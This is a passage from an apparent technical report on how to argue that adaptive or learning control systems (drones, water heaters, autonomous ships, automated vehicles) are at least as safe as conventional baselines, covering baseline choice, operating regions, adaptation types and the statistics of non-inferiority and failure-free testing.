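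These rules are a useful test of the baselines in the table, although they do not bind drone makers. The older drone could qualify if a regulator would still approve it today and it flies similar missions. The unbuilt conventional controller could not qualify, because it has no record of use. Neither could the version with adaptation switched off, unless somebody had operated it that way. The most relevant baseline for RC1 may therefore have the least evidence to support it.

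### Human driving as the baseline

Automated vehicles are usually compared with human drivers. The principle of positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than human driving. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links this principle to the recommendations of a German ethics commission in 2017. The commission also proposed other conditions, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash, but Koopman and Widen note that the car industry usually singles out the risk balance.

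People disagree about which human drivers should be the baseline. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards for Britain: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied to their consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The never-at-fault driver is close to an absolute standard, because it permits no accident that is the vehicle's fault.

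The choice between the other two matters because a minority of drivers may cause a large share of crashes. Suppose that drunk, tired or distracted drivers drive a tenth of all miles and cause half of all crashes. The remaining drivers would then crash at about 56% of the average rate per mile. An automated vehicle that crashed 30% less often than average would still crash about a quarter more often than those remaining drivers.

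Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's consultation on these principles, *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026), proposed setting the standard at that level and no higher. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had called that level unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay vehicles that would save lives.

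The accident rate of careful and competent drivers is also hard to measure, because accident statistics cover all drivers and nobody records how many miles the careful ones drive. Members of the public who discussed the "careful and competent" standard in government workshops mostly described it as a set of behaviours, such as adapting to conditions, rather than a crash rate. An assessor can check a vehicle against a list of behaviours, but this does not show how its accident rate compares with any driver's. Evidence about accident rates still tends to cover broader groups of drivers. The department cites research by Waymo, a robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. It treats this as evidence about the average driver, and cautions that the result may not hold for other companies or for British roads.

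The public may not accept either baseline. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees, in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average, and experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which people wanted automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers. People who believe they drive better than average may therefore think that a vehicle safer than the average driver is still less safe than they are. Pedestrians and cyclists have less reason to make this comparison, since other people's driving endangers them. A 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues found that they viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

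The British act also requires the principles to aim for better road safety than there would be without automated vehicles. This second baseline is a hypothetical Britain without these vehicles, and it would presumably include the passengers whom robotaxis draw away from buses.

### Objections to arguing by comparison

Comparing a new system with a baseline can allow the baseline's faults to carry over. If a conventional controller behaves badly when ice forms on the wings, an adaptive controller that matches it in every test will behave badly too, and still pass. The railway rules address this by restricting the choice of baseline. STRMTG states that equivalence to an unsatisfactory system cannot justify putting a new one into service. This is a sensible restriction, but it requires somebody to judge the baseline acceptable first. They might compare it with a still older system, but at some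 point they need a view about how much risk is tolerable.

Developers can also pick a baseline that is easy to beat, such as an obsolete product or a badly tuned controller. Independent review of the choice helps prevent this, as does the EU condition that the reference must still qualify for approval. The French guide goes further by requiring developers to identify where the reference's design falls short of current good practice and justify any gaps that remain. These measures don't fully address a baseline that exists only on paper, so the developer could ask engineers with no stake in the adaptive system to design it.

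A lower average risk may hide a higher risk to one group. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed had been pedestrians, there would now be 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians, and all of the benefit would have gone to other road users. The safety charity RoSPA similarly warned the British government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could mask important differences.

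One answer is to set more than one criterion. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates global criteria, which apply to a vehicle's overall risk, from criteria for particular scenarios. A limit on risk when a pedestrian crosses at night, for example, would help expose the problem. Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which a positive risk balance might be only one. Other constraints could limit the risk to particular groups or forbid certain behaviour. Their example is a car that rolls through stop signs when it detects no traffic. Even if this prevented rear-end collisions and made driving safer overall, many people would consider it unreasonable to automate a breach of traffic law.

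Koopman and Widen acknowledge that these constraints may rule out a design that would reduce total harm. The constraints also require more data, because dividing accidents by road user, time of day and district soon leaves very few in each category. It seems sensible to choose the groups before seeing the results, starting with people who bear the risk without using the vehicle.

Some functions, such as landing the drone after severe wing damage, have no conventional counterpart. The developer can still use comparison for ordinary flight and argue separately that these functions are safe. STRMTG takes a similar approach to routes. It considers every route unique, so a developer must always analyse the safety of the actual route, even if the vehicle itself has a good reference.

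### When to add an absolute claim

A developer should add an absolute claim when nobody has shown that the baseline is acceptably safe, or when the baseline's risk is so uncertain that "no worse" could permit almost any level of risk. A developer should also add one when the system does something the baseline cannot do.

New hazards need an acceptance criterion that does not depend on the baseline. A group of robotaxis in San Francisco all stopped at once because the mobile network was overloaded during a concert elsewhere in the city, which does not happen to human drivers. A learning controller could similarly spread the same learned error across a fleet if its aircraft share what they learn. The baseline has no corresponding failure, so its accident record cannot be used to decide how much of this risk to accept.

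Adaptation can also increase total risk by increasing use. If it makes drones cheap enough to fly ten times as often, and each flight is as safe as before, people on the ground face ten times the risk. The claim that each flight is no less safe than the baseline would still be true. An absolute limit on the yearly risk to a person living under the route would account for the extra flights.

Regulators may require both claims in any case. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The January draft required a system both to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The rules are of limited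 help to developers of systems that learn while driving, because automated driving systems cannot rely on self-modifying, real-time learning, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones.

The two kinds of claim differ partly in degree. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines the grounds for accepting risk in ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards from the limitations of a vehicle's intended functions, and concludes that all of these grounds need a benchmark. One of them, minimum endogenous mortality, bases its limit on people's natural death rate. A fixed target may thus have started as a comparison, but a developer cannot make it easier to meet by choosing a worse baseline.

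### Comparative arguments for AI systems

The same questions arise for AI systems that do not control vehicles. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates based on a review of 112 studies. Lee, Zhu and colleagues call comparative claims "marginal" and recommend them where developers cannot quantify absolute safety. Other arguments in their scheme rely on layers of safeguards, estimates of risk, or limits to what the system can do. Comparison was fairly rare in the work they reviewed. They list nine studies that explicitly argue this way and 38 that argue from safeguards and similar controls.

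Under their template, the developer must define the comparator and show that both systems face the same task, with matching data and operating context. The developer must also analyse any remaining differences that could distort the result, and justify the choice of comparator by its track record or by earlier official decisions. The evidence should include independent audits of whether the tests were fair. The developer also needs to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the baseline that still counts as "no worse", and show with a stated level of confidence that the real shortfall is no larger.

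Lee and colleagues apply the template to a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who assess each tender. No correct scores exist for tenders, so the baseline was a pair of human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-AI pairs 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

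The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so consistency is a weak measure of whether tenders are assessed fairly. If the percentages are shares of tenders, the gap between the pairs is less than half a tender. The margin is also confusing, because Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on the difference between the two pairs but then compare the AI pair's own rate of 2.8% with a threshold of 5%, which is an absolute test. As a limit on the difference, five percentage points would be very generous, because an AI pair that was inconsistent 8% of the time would still count as no worse than a human pair at 3%.

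They also chose not to develop a separate argument for the comparator, since procurement policy already accepts pairs of human reviewers. Yet they designed this template for cases where nobody may ever have rigorously validated the existing system. Under the EU's railway rules, official acceptance of the human pairs would not be enough, because a reference system must also have proved safe in use.

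## The operating region over which safety is claimed

A drone that handles gusts well near sea level may be harder to control at 3,000 metres, where the air is thinner. A claim that it is at least as safe as a conventional drone therefore needs an operating region, the set of system states and environmental conditions that the claim covers.

### Specifying a region

For the drone, the region would include environmental conditions such as wind speed and air temperature, and system states such as airspeed, weight and battery charge. It would also include assumptions about failures and damage. For example, the developer might claim that the drone remains safe if any one sensor fails, or if a wing loses up to a tenth of its area.

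The developer has to say which combinations of conditions the claim covers, not just give a separate range for each quantity. The drone might be safe in strong wind with a full battery and in light wind with a low one, but unable to get home against a strong wind on a low battery.

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) divides the operating region of an autonomous ship into 18 "situations". Each situation combines the density of two types of nearby vessel (none, low or high for each type) with the shortest time to a collision (short or long). Two of the 18 have no other vessels and so no possible collision. Engineers can easily check such a list for gaps, but it treats all conditions within a situation as alike, however much the real danger varies.

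An adaptive controller's state also includes what it has learned, so the claim that it is no less safe than the baseline must hold for every learned state it could reach within the operating region.

Conditions may also change during operation. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes how companies run autonomous vehicles only in "sunny day" conditions and halt them if the weather worsens. A drone cannot simply halt in mid-air, so its developer must consider what happens if the weather changes mid-flight.

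### Damage that no controller can contain

Alexander and colleagues use the term "extreme loss of capability" for damage that no control system can contain. If a drone loses a whole wing, for instance, its remaining control surfaces may not be able to keep it level whatever the controller does. The York goals for keeping an aircraft within safe bounds apply only up to this limit.

The limit also gives a way to judge how much adaptation helps. Alexander and colleagues suggest measuring how far the adaptive controller extends safe operation beyond the edge of the conventional controller's abnormal but safe region, towards extreme loss of capability. Suppose that the conventional controller copes with the loss of up to 10% of a wing, the adaptive one copes with up to 25%, and no controller could cope with more than 40%. The adaptive controller then covers half the distance from 10% to 40%.

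Alexander and colleagues warn that the progression is not linear and that a simple measure is unlikely. In the example, "half the distance" could mean almost any safety benefit. If most damaged drones lose 10% to 15% of a wing, the adaptive controller would save nearly all of them, but if most lose more than 30%, it would save very few.

Before testing the controller, the developer should work out from the aircraft's aerodynamics the most severe damage that any controller could handle. Otherwise, the developer could easily explain away any crash by saying that the damage was too severe.

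According to the York report, an ideal design would keep the aircraft flying right up to the limit and then lose control "immediately", but this may not be ideal for people on the ground. A damaged drone that comes down early in an empty field is less dangerous than one that flies on and falls on a town. The safety case should therefore specify what counts as a safe outcome, as well as how much damage the drone can survive.

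Alexander and colleagues propose supporting the claim about damage by simulating "damage hypotheses", types of damage that the adaptive controller can handle but the conventional one cannot. They asked NASA for guidance on how to define and validate these hypotheses, and expected that developers could at best argue that the simulated damage was credible and challenging. A developer who chose the hypotheses after seeing which ones the adaptive controller could handle would make the operating region look larger than it is, so the results should include the damage that the controller could not handle.

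### Conditions in which nobody would use the baseline

A comparative safety claim must specify the operating region of both systems, because the two may not operate in the same conditions. For example, a hypothetical operator might ground its conventional drones when the wind exceeds 10 metres per second but fly its adaptive drones in stronger winds.

| | Flights per year | Losses per 10,000 flights | Losses per year |
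|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, lighter winds | 9,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Adaptive, lighter winds | 9,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Adaptive, stronger winds | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |

Flying the adaptive drone in stronger winds raises the operator's losses from 0.9 to 1.4 aircraft per year, because the operator would have kept the conventional drone on the ground in those winds. If the conventional drone would lose 20 aircraft per 10,000 flights there, the developer could say that the adaptive drone is four times as safe, but that comparison relies on flights nobody would have made.

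It is fair to ask whether an adaptive drone would handle wing damage better than a conventional one, because the operator does not choose the damage and a conventional drone that hits a bird has to deal with it too. For conditions that an operator chooses to enter, the developer should instead compare the flight with what people would otherwise have done, or make an absolute claim that the risk is acceptable.

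The operating region can also be smaller for the adaptive system than for the conventional one. If the developer has no evidence about how the controller learns over cities, the operator may keep using conventional drones there. The developer should then compare the adaptive and conventional drones only on flights outside cities.

### Adapting by avoiding danger

Adaptation can also make a system safer by keeping it out of situations it cannot handle. Vázquez and colleagues' ship does this when it leaves its operational design domain, the conditions its designers planned for. Their program, SAVE, models the voyage as a Markov chain, in which each situation has a fixed probability of leading to each other situation or to a failure. A model checker then calculates the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations.

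As new data arrive, SAVE updates the probabilities and checks them against two limits. The probability of having too little time to avoid a collision must stay below 0.99, and the probability of a near-catastrophic collision must stay below 0.95. If either probability exceeds its limit, SAVE finds the worst situation and changes the model so that the ship goes no further after reaching it. It then recalculates the risk, and can block up to four situations this way. Blocking a situation corresponds to the ship making a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

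Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE on 20 variants of a simplified simulation, with random disturbances to the probabilities. A fixed controller broke at least one limit in all 20, while SAVE stayed within every limit in 14.

The result is little evidence of whether the adaptive ship is at least as safe as the fixed one. The fixed controller failed in all 20 variants, so they could not reveal harm that adaptation might do in situations the fixed controller would have handled. The limits are also very loose, because a ship with a 94% chance of a near-catastrophic collision within 50 situations would meet them. The model also assumes that the ship can stop safely, but stopping in a busy shipping lane could cause a collision. Vázquez and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to add the crash stop in future work.

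### Four types of adaptation

The evidence a developer needs depends on what adaptation can change and when engineers can check the result. In 2022, Diemert and Weber used these two factors to sort adaptations into four types. One of their examples is a water heater, which is in a hazardous state if the water leaving it exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds. The versions of the heater below are illustrative.

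**Type 0** adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions. The heater might change how often it sends water-use data to its owner's phone. The developer has to show that this cannot interfere with heating. Diemert and Weber (2023) warn in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* that even collecting data can interfere, for instance if constant requests leave a controller with too little processor time for critical tasks.

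**Type I** adaptation chooses from a fixed set of options, each of which the developer shows before operation to be safe throughout the operating region. Suppose the heater has three sets of gains, the numbers that set how strongly it adjusts the heating power when the water is too hot or too cold. If each set keeps the water within the temperature limits at every flow from 2 to 12 litres per minute, the heater can choose whichever uses least energy. The developer must still consider whether a fault could corrupt the stored gains or apply a set that is not on the list.

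**Type II** adaptation also uses a fixed set of options, but some are safe only under certain constraints. At half the flow, the same change in heating power changes the water temperature by twice as much, so a controller with gains that work well at 8 litres per minute may overreact at 4. Before using a strong set of gains that is safe only above 6 litres per minute, for example, the managing system must confirm that the flow is high enough and add this evidence to the safety case.

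Diemert and Weber classify their own heater as Type II. They found eight ways its control actions could be unsafe. In one, the heater records a change in flow too late, so it chooses its gains for conditions that no longer exist. The power needed to heat 8 litres per minute from 10 °C to 60 °C would heat 4 litres per minute to about 110 °C, so a late response to a closing tap could be dangerous.

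In **Type III** adaptation, the developer has not shown a set of options to be safe beforehand. The heater might learn new gains and simulate their effects before using them. The developer must show that this runtime check is reliable, and that the heater can fall back to a safe state if the check fails or finds no safe option. If the water passes 90 °C, the fallback must bring it back down within two seconds, even though the heater's hot metal parts will keep warming the water after the power goes off.

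### Whether constraints may loosen again

In 2022, Diemert and Weber allowed a Type II system to move only to options with constraints at least as strict as the current ones. If Sₖ is the set of conditions in which the system's k-th configuration is safe, the rule is

Sₖ₊₁ ⊆ Sₖ

so the region in which the system is safe can stay the same or shrink, but never grow.

Suppose the heater also has a general set of gains that is safe from 2 to 12 litres per minute. At 8 litres per minute, it could switch from the general set to the strong one, which is safe only above 6. If someone then turned off a tap and the flow fell to 4, the rule would stop the heater from returning to the general set, even though that set is safe at the new flow. The heater might have to stop heating instead.

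In their 2023 paper, Diemert and Weber relaxed the rule so that a system may return to an earlier configuration if current conditions satisfy that configuration's constraints. They kept the stricter version as a special case, Type IIb. The change makes Type II much more useful for systems whose operating conditions vary back and forth, such as a water heater with changing flow.

However, the old rule did have the advantage that any conditions that are safe for the new configuration are also safe for the old one. If a switch from general to strong gains fails at 8 litres per minute, the general gains are still safe. If the switch back fails at 4 litres per minute, the heater is left with the strong gains, which could overheat the water. It would be safer to switch back at 7 litres per minute, when both sets are safe, but the flow may fall too quickly for this when a tap closes.

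The relaxed rule also lets the heater switch back and forth repeatedly. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. The developer therefore needs evidence about the switching as well as each set of gains, and might require the heater to wait a minimum time between switches.

*Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a 2025 study of mobile robots, takes an approach close to the relaxed Type II. Its method uses observations of the robot and its surroundings to work out which adaptations are currently safe, and the robot can then choose freely among them. To combine imprecise information from several sources, the method uses fuzzy inference, which allows a condition to be partly true. This could help a heater with an unreliable flow sensor, but the developer would still have to decide how true "the flow is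 high enough" must be before the heater uses its strong gains.

### What each type allows a developer to claim

Diemert and Weber's types concern whether an adaptation is safe, not whether it is as safe as a baseline, but they suggest how strong a comparative claim a developer could make before the system enters service.

| Type | Comparative claim it could support |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system is as safe as the baseline throughout the region, because its safety-critical behaviour is the same |
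| I | The system is at least as safe throughout the region, if every option is |
| II | The system is at least as safe wherever an option's constraints hold and the system checks them correctly |
| III | The system is at least as safe if its runtime check reliably rejects options that are worse than the baseline |

The condition for Type I matters because an option can meet a safety target and still be less safe than the baseline. If the target allows one overheating per million hours and the conventional heater overheats once in ten million hours, an option that only just meets the target overheats ten times as often. But if the developer shows that every option is at least as safe as the conventional heater in all conditions, then only switching between options could add risk, whichever option the adaptive heater selects.

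For Type II, the developer must also look for gaps between the options. If one set of gains is safe from 2 to 5 litres per minute and another from 6 to 12, neither is safe at 5.5. A conventional heater that works from 2 to 12 would be safer at that flow, so the adaptive heater would need another option or a fallback.

The quality of the flow readings could matter more than the evidence for each set of gains. Suppose late readings leave the heater with the wrong gains for one hour a year, and the heater has a 1% chance of overheating during that hour. About one in a hundred such heaters would overheat each year, however thoroughly the developer had tested each set of gains in the conditions it was meant for.

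Type III leaves the most doubt because the developer cannot test the options in advance. Suppose the heater considers 10,000 possible sets of gains, of which 100 are unsafe, and its simulation rejects 99 of those. Only about one in 10,000 of the accepted sets is unsafe, but the heater will choose that one every time if it selects for speed and the unsafe set heats fastest. The developer therefore needs to know how often the options the heater chooses are unsafe, which may be much more often than accepted options are in general.

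The runtime check can also go wrong because its model of the world is wrong. Diemert and Weber give an example for UNDERSEA, an unmanned underwater vehicle that they classify as Type III. One of its sensors slows down, and because the vehicle has an inaccurate model of how speed affects the sensors, it chooses a speed that is too high for them and records inaccurate measurements. The check may have worked as designed, since it relied on the same model.

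Failing to adapt can also be dangerous. In DeltaIoT, a wireless sensor network that reports incidents to security staff, interference might stop some sensors from sending data. If the network's goals conflict, it may find no configuration that satisfies them all and keep the current one. An incident could then go unreported.

Diemert and Weber identified 29 potentially unsafe control actions for DeltaIoT and 45 for UNDERSEA, compared with eight for the water heater. Both systems are also more complicated than a water heater, so the higher counts do not show that Type III is more dangerous. They did not formally test whether other analysts would get similar results, or whether their method finds more hazards than the general method it extends.

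UNDERSEA is Type III because it generates its options in operation and verifies them with a model checker. SAVE would probably be Type III for a similar reason, though Vázquez and colleagues do not use the taxonomy. It may choose among controllers that engineers designed earlier, but it relies on a runtime calculation to decide whether the ship can continue safely in conditions the engineers did not anticipate.

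In the 2026 thesis, Diemert still uses an adaptation's effect on the safety case to reason about whether the adaptation is safe. A system that makes this judgement itself needs a confidence threshold. Diemert points out that it is unclear how to set this threshold, or whether a rise in confidence from 0.87 to 0.89 means anything. Diemert proposes expressing confidence in words such as "high", with explicit rules for combining judgements. This may make the reasoning easier for people to follow, but somebody must still decide which confidence levels permit the heater to use its new gains.

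A developer can avoid much of this doubt by limiting what the system may learn. If engineers prove that the heater is safe with any gains between two fixed values, and it can learn only values in that range, its adaptation is much like Type I with unlimited options. Rushby suggests proving that a flight controller works for any values it might learn, which would have the same effect. But engineers can prove this only for conditions they have modelled. After damage that nobody had imagined, the developer may still have to rely on a runtime check.

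## Comparing the two systems by test and by statistics

Engineers who limit what a controller may learn must still show that it behaves well within those limits. Alexander and colleagues offer two ways, called V1 and V2, to show this for a flight controller. In V1, engineers test the adaptive controller back to back with the conventional one, running both on the same inputs and comparing their behavior. In V2, they check that the adaptive controller handles the aircraft adequately in its own right.

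### Matching the baseline or meeting a standard

| Region, as defined by the conventional system | V1: back-to-back checks | V2: adequate handling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Behaviour matches the conventional controller's | Handling is as good as a conventional aircraft's |
| Abnormal but safe | Behaviour matches after the same faults | Handling is acceptable, perhaps no worse than a "major" failure condition |
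| Unsafe | No safe behaviour to match, so engineers simulate damage that only the adaptive controller should survive | Handling is acceptable, perhaps no worse than a "hazardous" failure condition |

In DO-178B, a "major" condition significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and a "hazardous" condition does so to a much greater extent.

V1 supports RC1 directly, at least in the first two regions. V2 supports it only if the handling standard is as demanding as the baseline. Otherwise, as with the water heater's overheating target, the adaptive controller could meet the standard and still be worse than the conventional one. However, V2 still works where the conventional controller cannot fly safely.

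Alexander and colleagues at York hoped the design process would produce evidence for V2. For example, a developer might train a neural network until its handling errors fell within a set bound. If an automatic search produced the controller, engineers might distrust the search but still trust the value function, the formula that scores each candidate design. If the controller keeps learning in flight, this evidence covers only its state at the end of training. The researchers acknowledged that their assumption that testing or simulation would be enough to validate an adaptive controller might be wrong.

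### Setting a tolerance for "the same"

Back-to-back testing is harder for controllers than for most software, because a controller's commands affect its later inputs. If the adaptive controller moves the rudder slightly further in a gust than the baseline would, the drone will be in a different position a second later, and its sensors will give different readings.

Engineers can let the conventional controller fly the drone while the adaptive one receives the same readings and calculates commands that are not used. This compares the commands cleanly but doesn't show where the adaptive controller would have taken the drone. They can instead simulate two drones, one under each controller, that start in the same state and meet the same gusts. Comparing their flight paths is closer to what RC1 requires.

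The tolerance should come from the safety margin. Suppose the conventional drone always stays at least 2 metres inside the edge of its flight corridor. If the adaptive drone is never more than 1.5 metres from where the conventional one would have been, it stays at least half a metre inside. With a tolerance of 3 metres, it could leave the corridor even if the two paths looked close together on a plot.

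Timing needs a tolerance too. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and turns half a second late can be 10 metres from its twin, even if both follow the same line over the ground. That may not matter in an empty corridor, but it could if other aircraft are crossing.

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines a measure of how close two systems' outputs are, then uses existing software tools to search for starting conditions and inputs that make the outputs differ by more than a given tolerance. Two drones that agree to within 1 metre also agree to within 2, so the search can narrow in on the smallest tolerance for which it finds no violation. Such a search is a better use of test time than flying typical missions, though finding no violation does not prove that none exists.

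Noise complicates the comparison, because even the same controller will not fly exactly the same path twice. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) considers a neural-network controller as a replacement for one that uses a model to plan ahead. It compares how long the system takes to settle under each, allowing for randomness. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) instead puts a probabilistic bound on the distance between two systems' trajectories, and shows that systems that are close in this sense satisfy similar specifications.

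How similar the two drones are in safety depends on the probabilities. If the conventional drone keeps its 2-metre margin on 99.9% of flights, and the adaptive drone stays within 1.5 metres of the conventional drone on 99%, the adaptive drone stays in the corridor on at least 98.9%. But it could leave the corridor on up to 11 flights in 1,000, compared with at most one for the conventional drone. A close match on most flights is therefore weak evidence about rare failures.

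### Testing what the controller has learned

The behaviour of an adaptive controller depends on its learned state as well as its inputs, so engineers need to sample both. They can sample learned states by simulating many learning histories, saving copies of the controller along the way, and giving every copy the same set of manoeuvres. This is better than picking learned values at random, which would waste effort on combinations that may never arise in service. The histories should include some that are likely to mislead the controller, such as months of calm weather before a storm or a sensor that slowly goes wrong.

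With a budget of 5,000 tests, engineers could run 1,000 manoeuvres on each of 5 copies or 100 manoeuvres on each of 50. If a tenth of the learned states are dangerous, there is a 59% chance that 5 independently chosen copies are all safe, in which case the tests will miss the problem. The chance that all 50 are safe is about 0.5%. Testing 50 copies is therefore much better, provided that 100 manoeuvres are enough to expose a dangerous state.

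Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analyse test results that depend on one another. In their extreme case, every result repeats the one before it. If p is the probability of failure, the probability of n successes in a row is 1 − p, the same as for a single success. Thousands of tests on one learned state could come close to this extreme if that state largely determined whether the controller failed.

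Tests of the controller in one state are also weak evidence about the next, because an update can change its response to inputs it used to handle well. Software engineers face the same problem when they fix a bug. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

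Engineers may be able to limit the size of each update to a learning controller, which is one possible advantage over repaired software. If they can prove that no update moves the flight path by more than 0.1 metres, a drone that was within 1 metre of the baseline will still be within 1.1 metres after the next update. After five updates, though, it could be 1.5 metres from the baseline, the most the tolerance allows.

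### The non-inferiority margin

Suppose the conventional controller has 20 hard landings in 1,000 simulated landings and the adaptive one has 22 in 1,000. An ordinary statistical test would find no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the controllers are equally safe, because with few landings the same test would miss even a large difference.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the developer sets the non-inferiority margin Δ, the shortfall that still counts as "no worse". The test starts from the assumption that the adaptive controller is worse by at least Δ, and the data must overturn it. In practice, engineers calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit on the difference in failure probability and check that it is below Δ. For reasonably large counts, the limit is approximately

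d + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the observed proportions of failures for the conventional and adaptive controllers, d is p₂ − p₁, and n is the number of tests of each.

With a margin of one percentage point, the 1,000 landings are not enough, because the observed difference is 0.2 points but the upper limit is about 1.3. If 5,000 landings with each controller gave the same proportions, the upper limit would be about 0.7 points and the adaptive controller would pass.

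"At least as safe" strictly means a margin of zero. But an adaptive controller exactly as safe as the baseline would pass a test with that margin only about one time in twenty, however many landings the engineers simulated. A margin above zero gives an equally safe system a reasonable chance of passing, but supports a weaker claim. The safety case should state that weaker claim explicitly, for instance "no more than one extra hard landing per hundred".

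For rare failures, a ratio is usually a better margin than a fixed difference. A margin of one percentage point is modest when the baseline fails 2% of the time. If the baseline fails once in 100,000 flights, the same margin would allow about a thousand times as many failures.

### What failure-free testing can show

Often the adaptive system does not fail at all during the test. If it has a fixed probability p of failing on each demand, and demands are independent, the probability that it survives n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, set this probability to 0.05:

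(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n

since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A system whose failure probability was above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The demands must also be typical of service, because 10,000 calm flights say very little about storms.

A system that operates continuously at a constant failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), and the same steps give a bound of 3/t on λ. To show that an adaptive controller is no worse than a baseline that fails once in 100,000 hours, engineers therefore need about 300,000 hours without a failure. Flying around the clock, one drone would take 34 years to accumulate those hours, and 100 drones would take about four months.

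Even then, an adaptive controller exactly as safe as the baseline would probably fail the test, because it would have only a 5% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a failure. It would need to be about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance. Engineers can reduce this problem by accepting a margin and allowing some failures. The table assumes that engineers know the baseline's rate exactly.

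| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failures allowed | Hours of testing | Chance that an equally safe controller passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the baseline | 0 | 300,000 | 5% |
| No more than twice the baseline's rate | 0 | 150,000 | 22% |
| No more than twice the baseline's rate | 12 | 972,000 | 82% |

A developer who wants a fair chance of passing needs nearly a million hours of testing, and an adaptive controller that passes could still be almost twice as dangerous as the conventional baseline.

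Civil aircraft have much stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a limit of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They show that if an observer with no prior knowledge sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the observer should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It would have to run for a billion hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more. Testing can support such a claim only if the observer already has strong reasons to believe it.

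### Pairing and simulation

Engineers can learn more from each test by exposing both controllers to exactly the same conditions. In the landing example, they might simulate 1,000 sets of gusts and have each controller land in every one. Suppose that both land hard in 18 of them, only the adaptive controller does in 4, and only the conventional one does in 2. The totals are still 22 and 20, but the 18 shared failures no longer add uncertainty to the comparison. The upper limit on the difference is about

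0.002 + 1.645 × √(4 + 2)/1,000 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percentage points, so the adaptive controller now passes with the one-point margin. Without pairing, engineers would need almost 7,000 landings with each controller for the same precision. The approximation is rough with only six unshared failures, and an exact method would be safer for a real case.

When only the adaptive controller fails, in conditions that the baseline handles safely, the failure is also the harm that the York assumption RC1A1 rules out. If no failures of the adaptive controller alone occur in n independent pairs of tests, their probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. At that confidence, the adaptive controller's overall failure probability exceeds the baseline's by at most about 3/n. Paired tests therefore check the assumption directly, but very rare failures still require a very large number of tests.

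Simulation makes it practical to test for many hours. A thousand simulated drones running at normal speed would cover 300,000 hours in under two weeks. Pairing also helps in simulation, because a simulator error, such as gusts that are slightly too weak, affects both controllers and may partly cancel out in the comparison.

Some simulator errors will not cancel when the two systems are compared in pairs. A learning controller can adapt to the simulator's quirks, such as a wing that always bends in the same way, while a fixed controller gains nothing from them. After severe damage, the result also depends on whether the simulator correctly models airflow over a broken wing. The pairs must also sample different learned states, because 1,000 pairs that use one saved copy of the controller test only that copy.

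### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers usually have evidence besides the test results, such as design analyses or the record of an earlier system. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with testing. The assessor first expresses belief about the failure probability as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results to get a posterior distribution.

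Few people could justify a whole distribution for p. An assessor might have good grounds for being 90% sure that p is below some figure, but no opinion about how the other 10% should be spread over higher values. Assessors often use a convenient formula for the rest of the distribution, and that formula can influence the answer as much as the evidence does.

In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then reports the least favourable result given by any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

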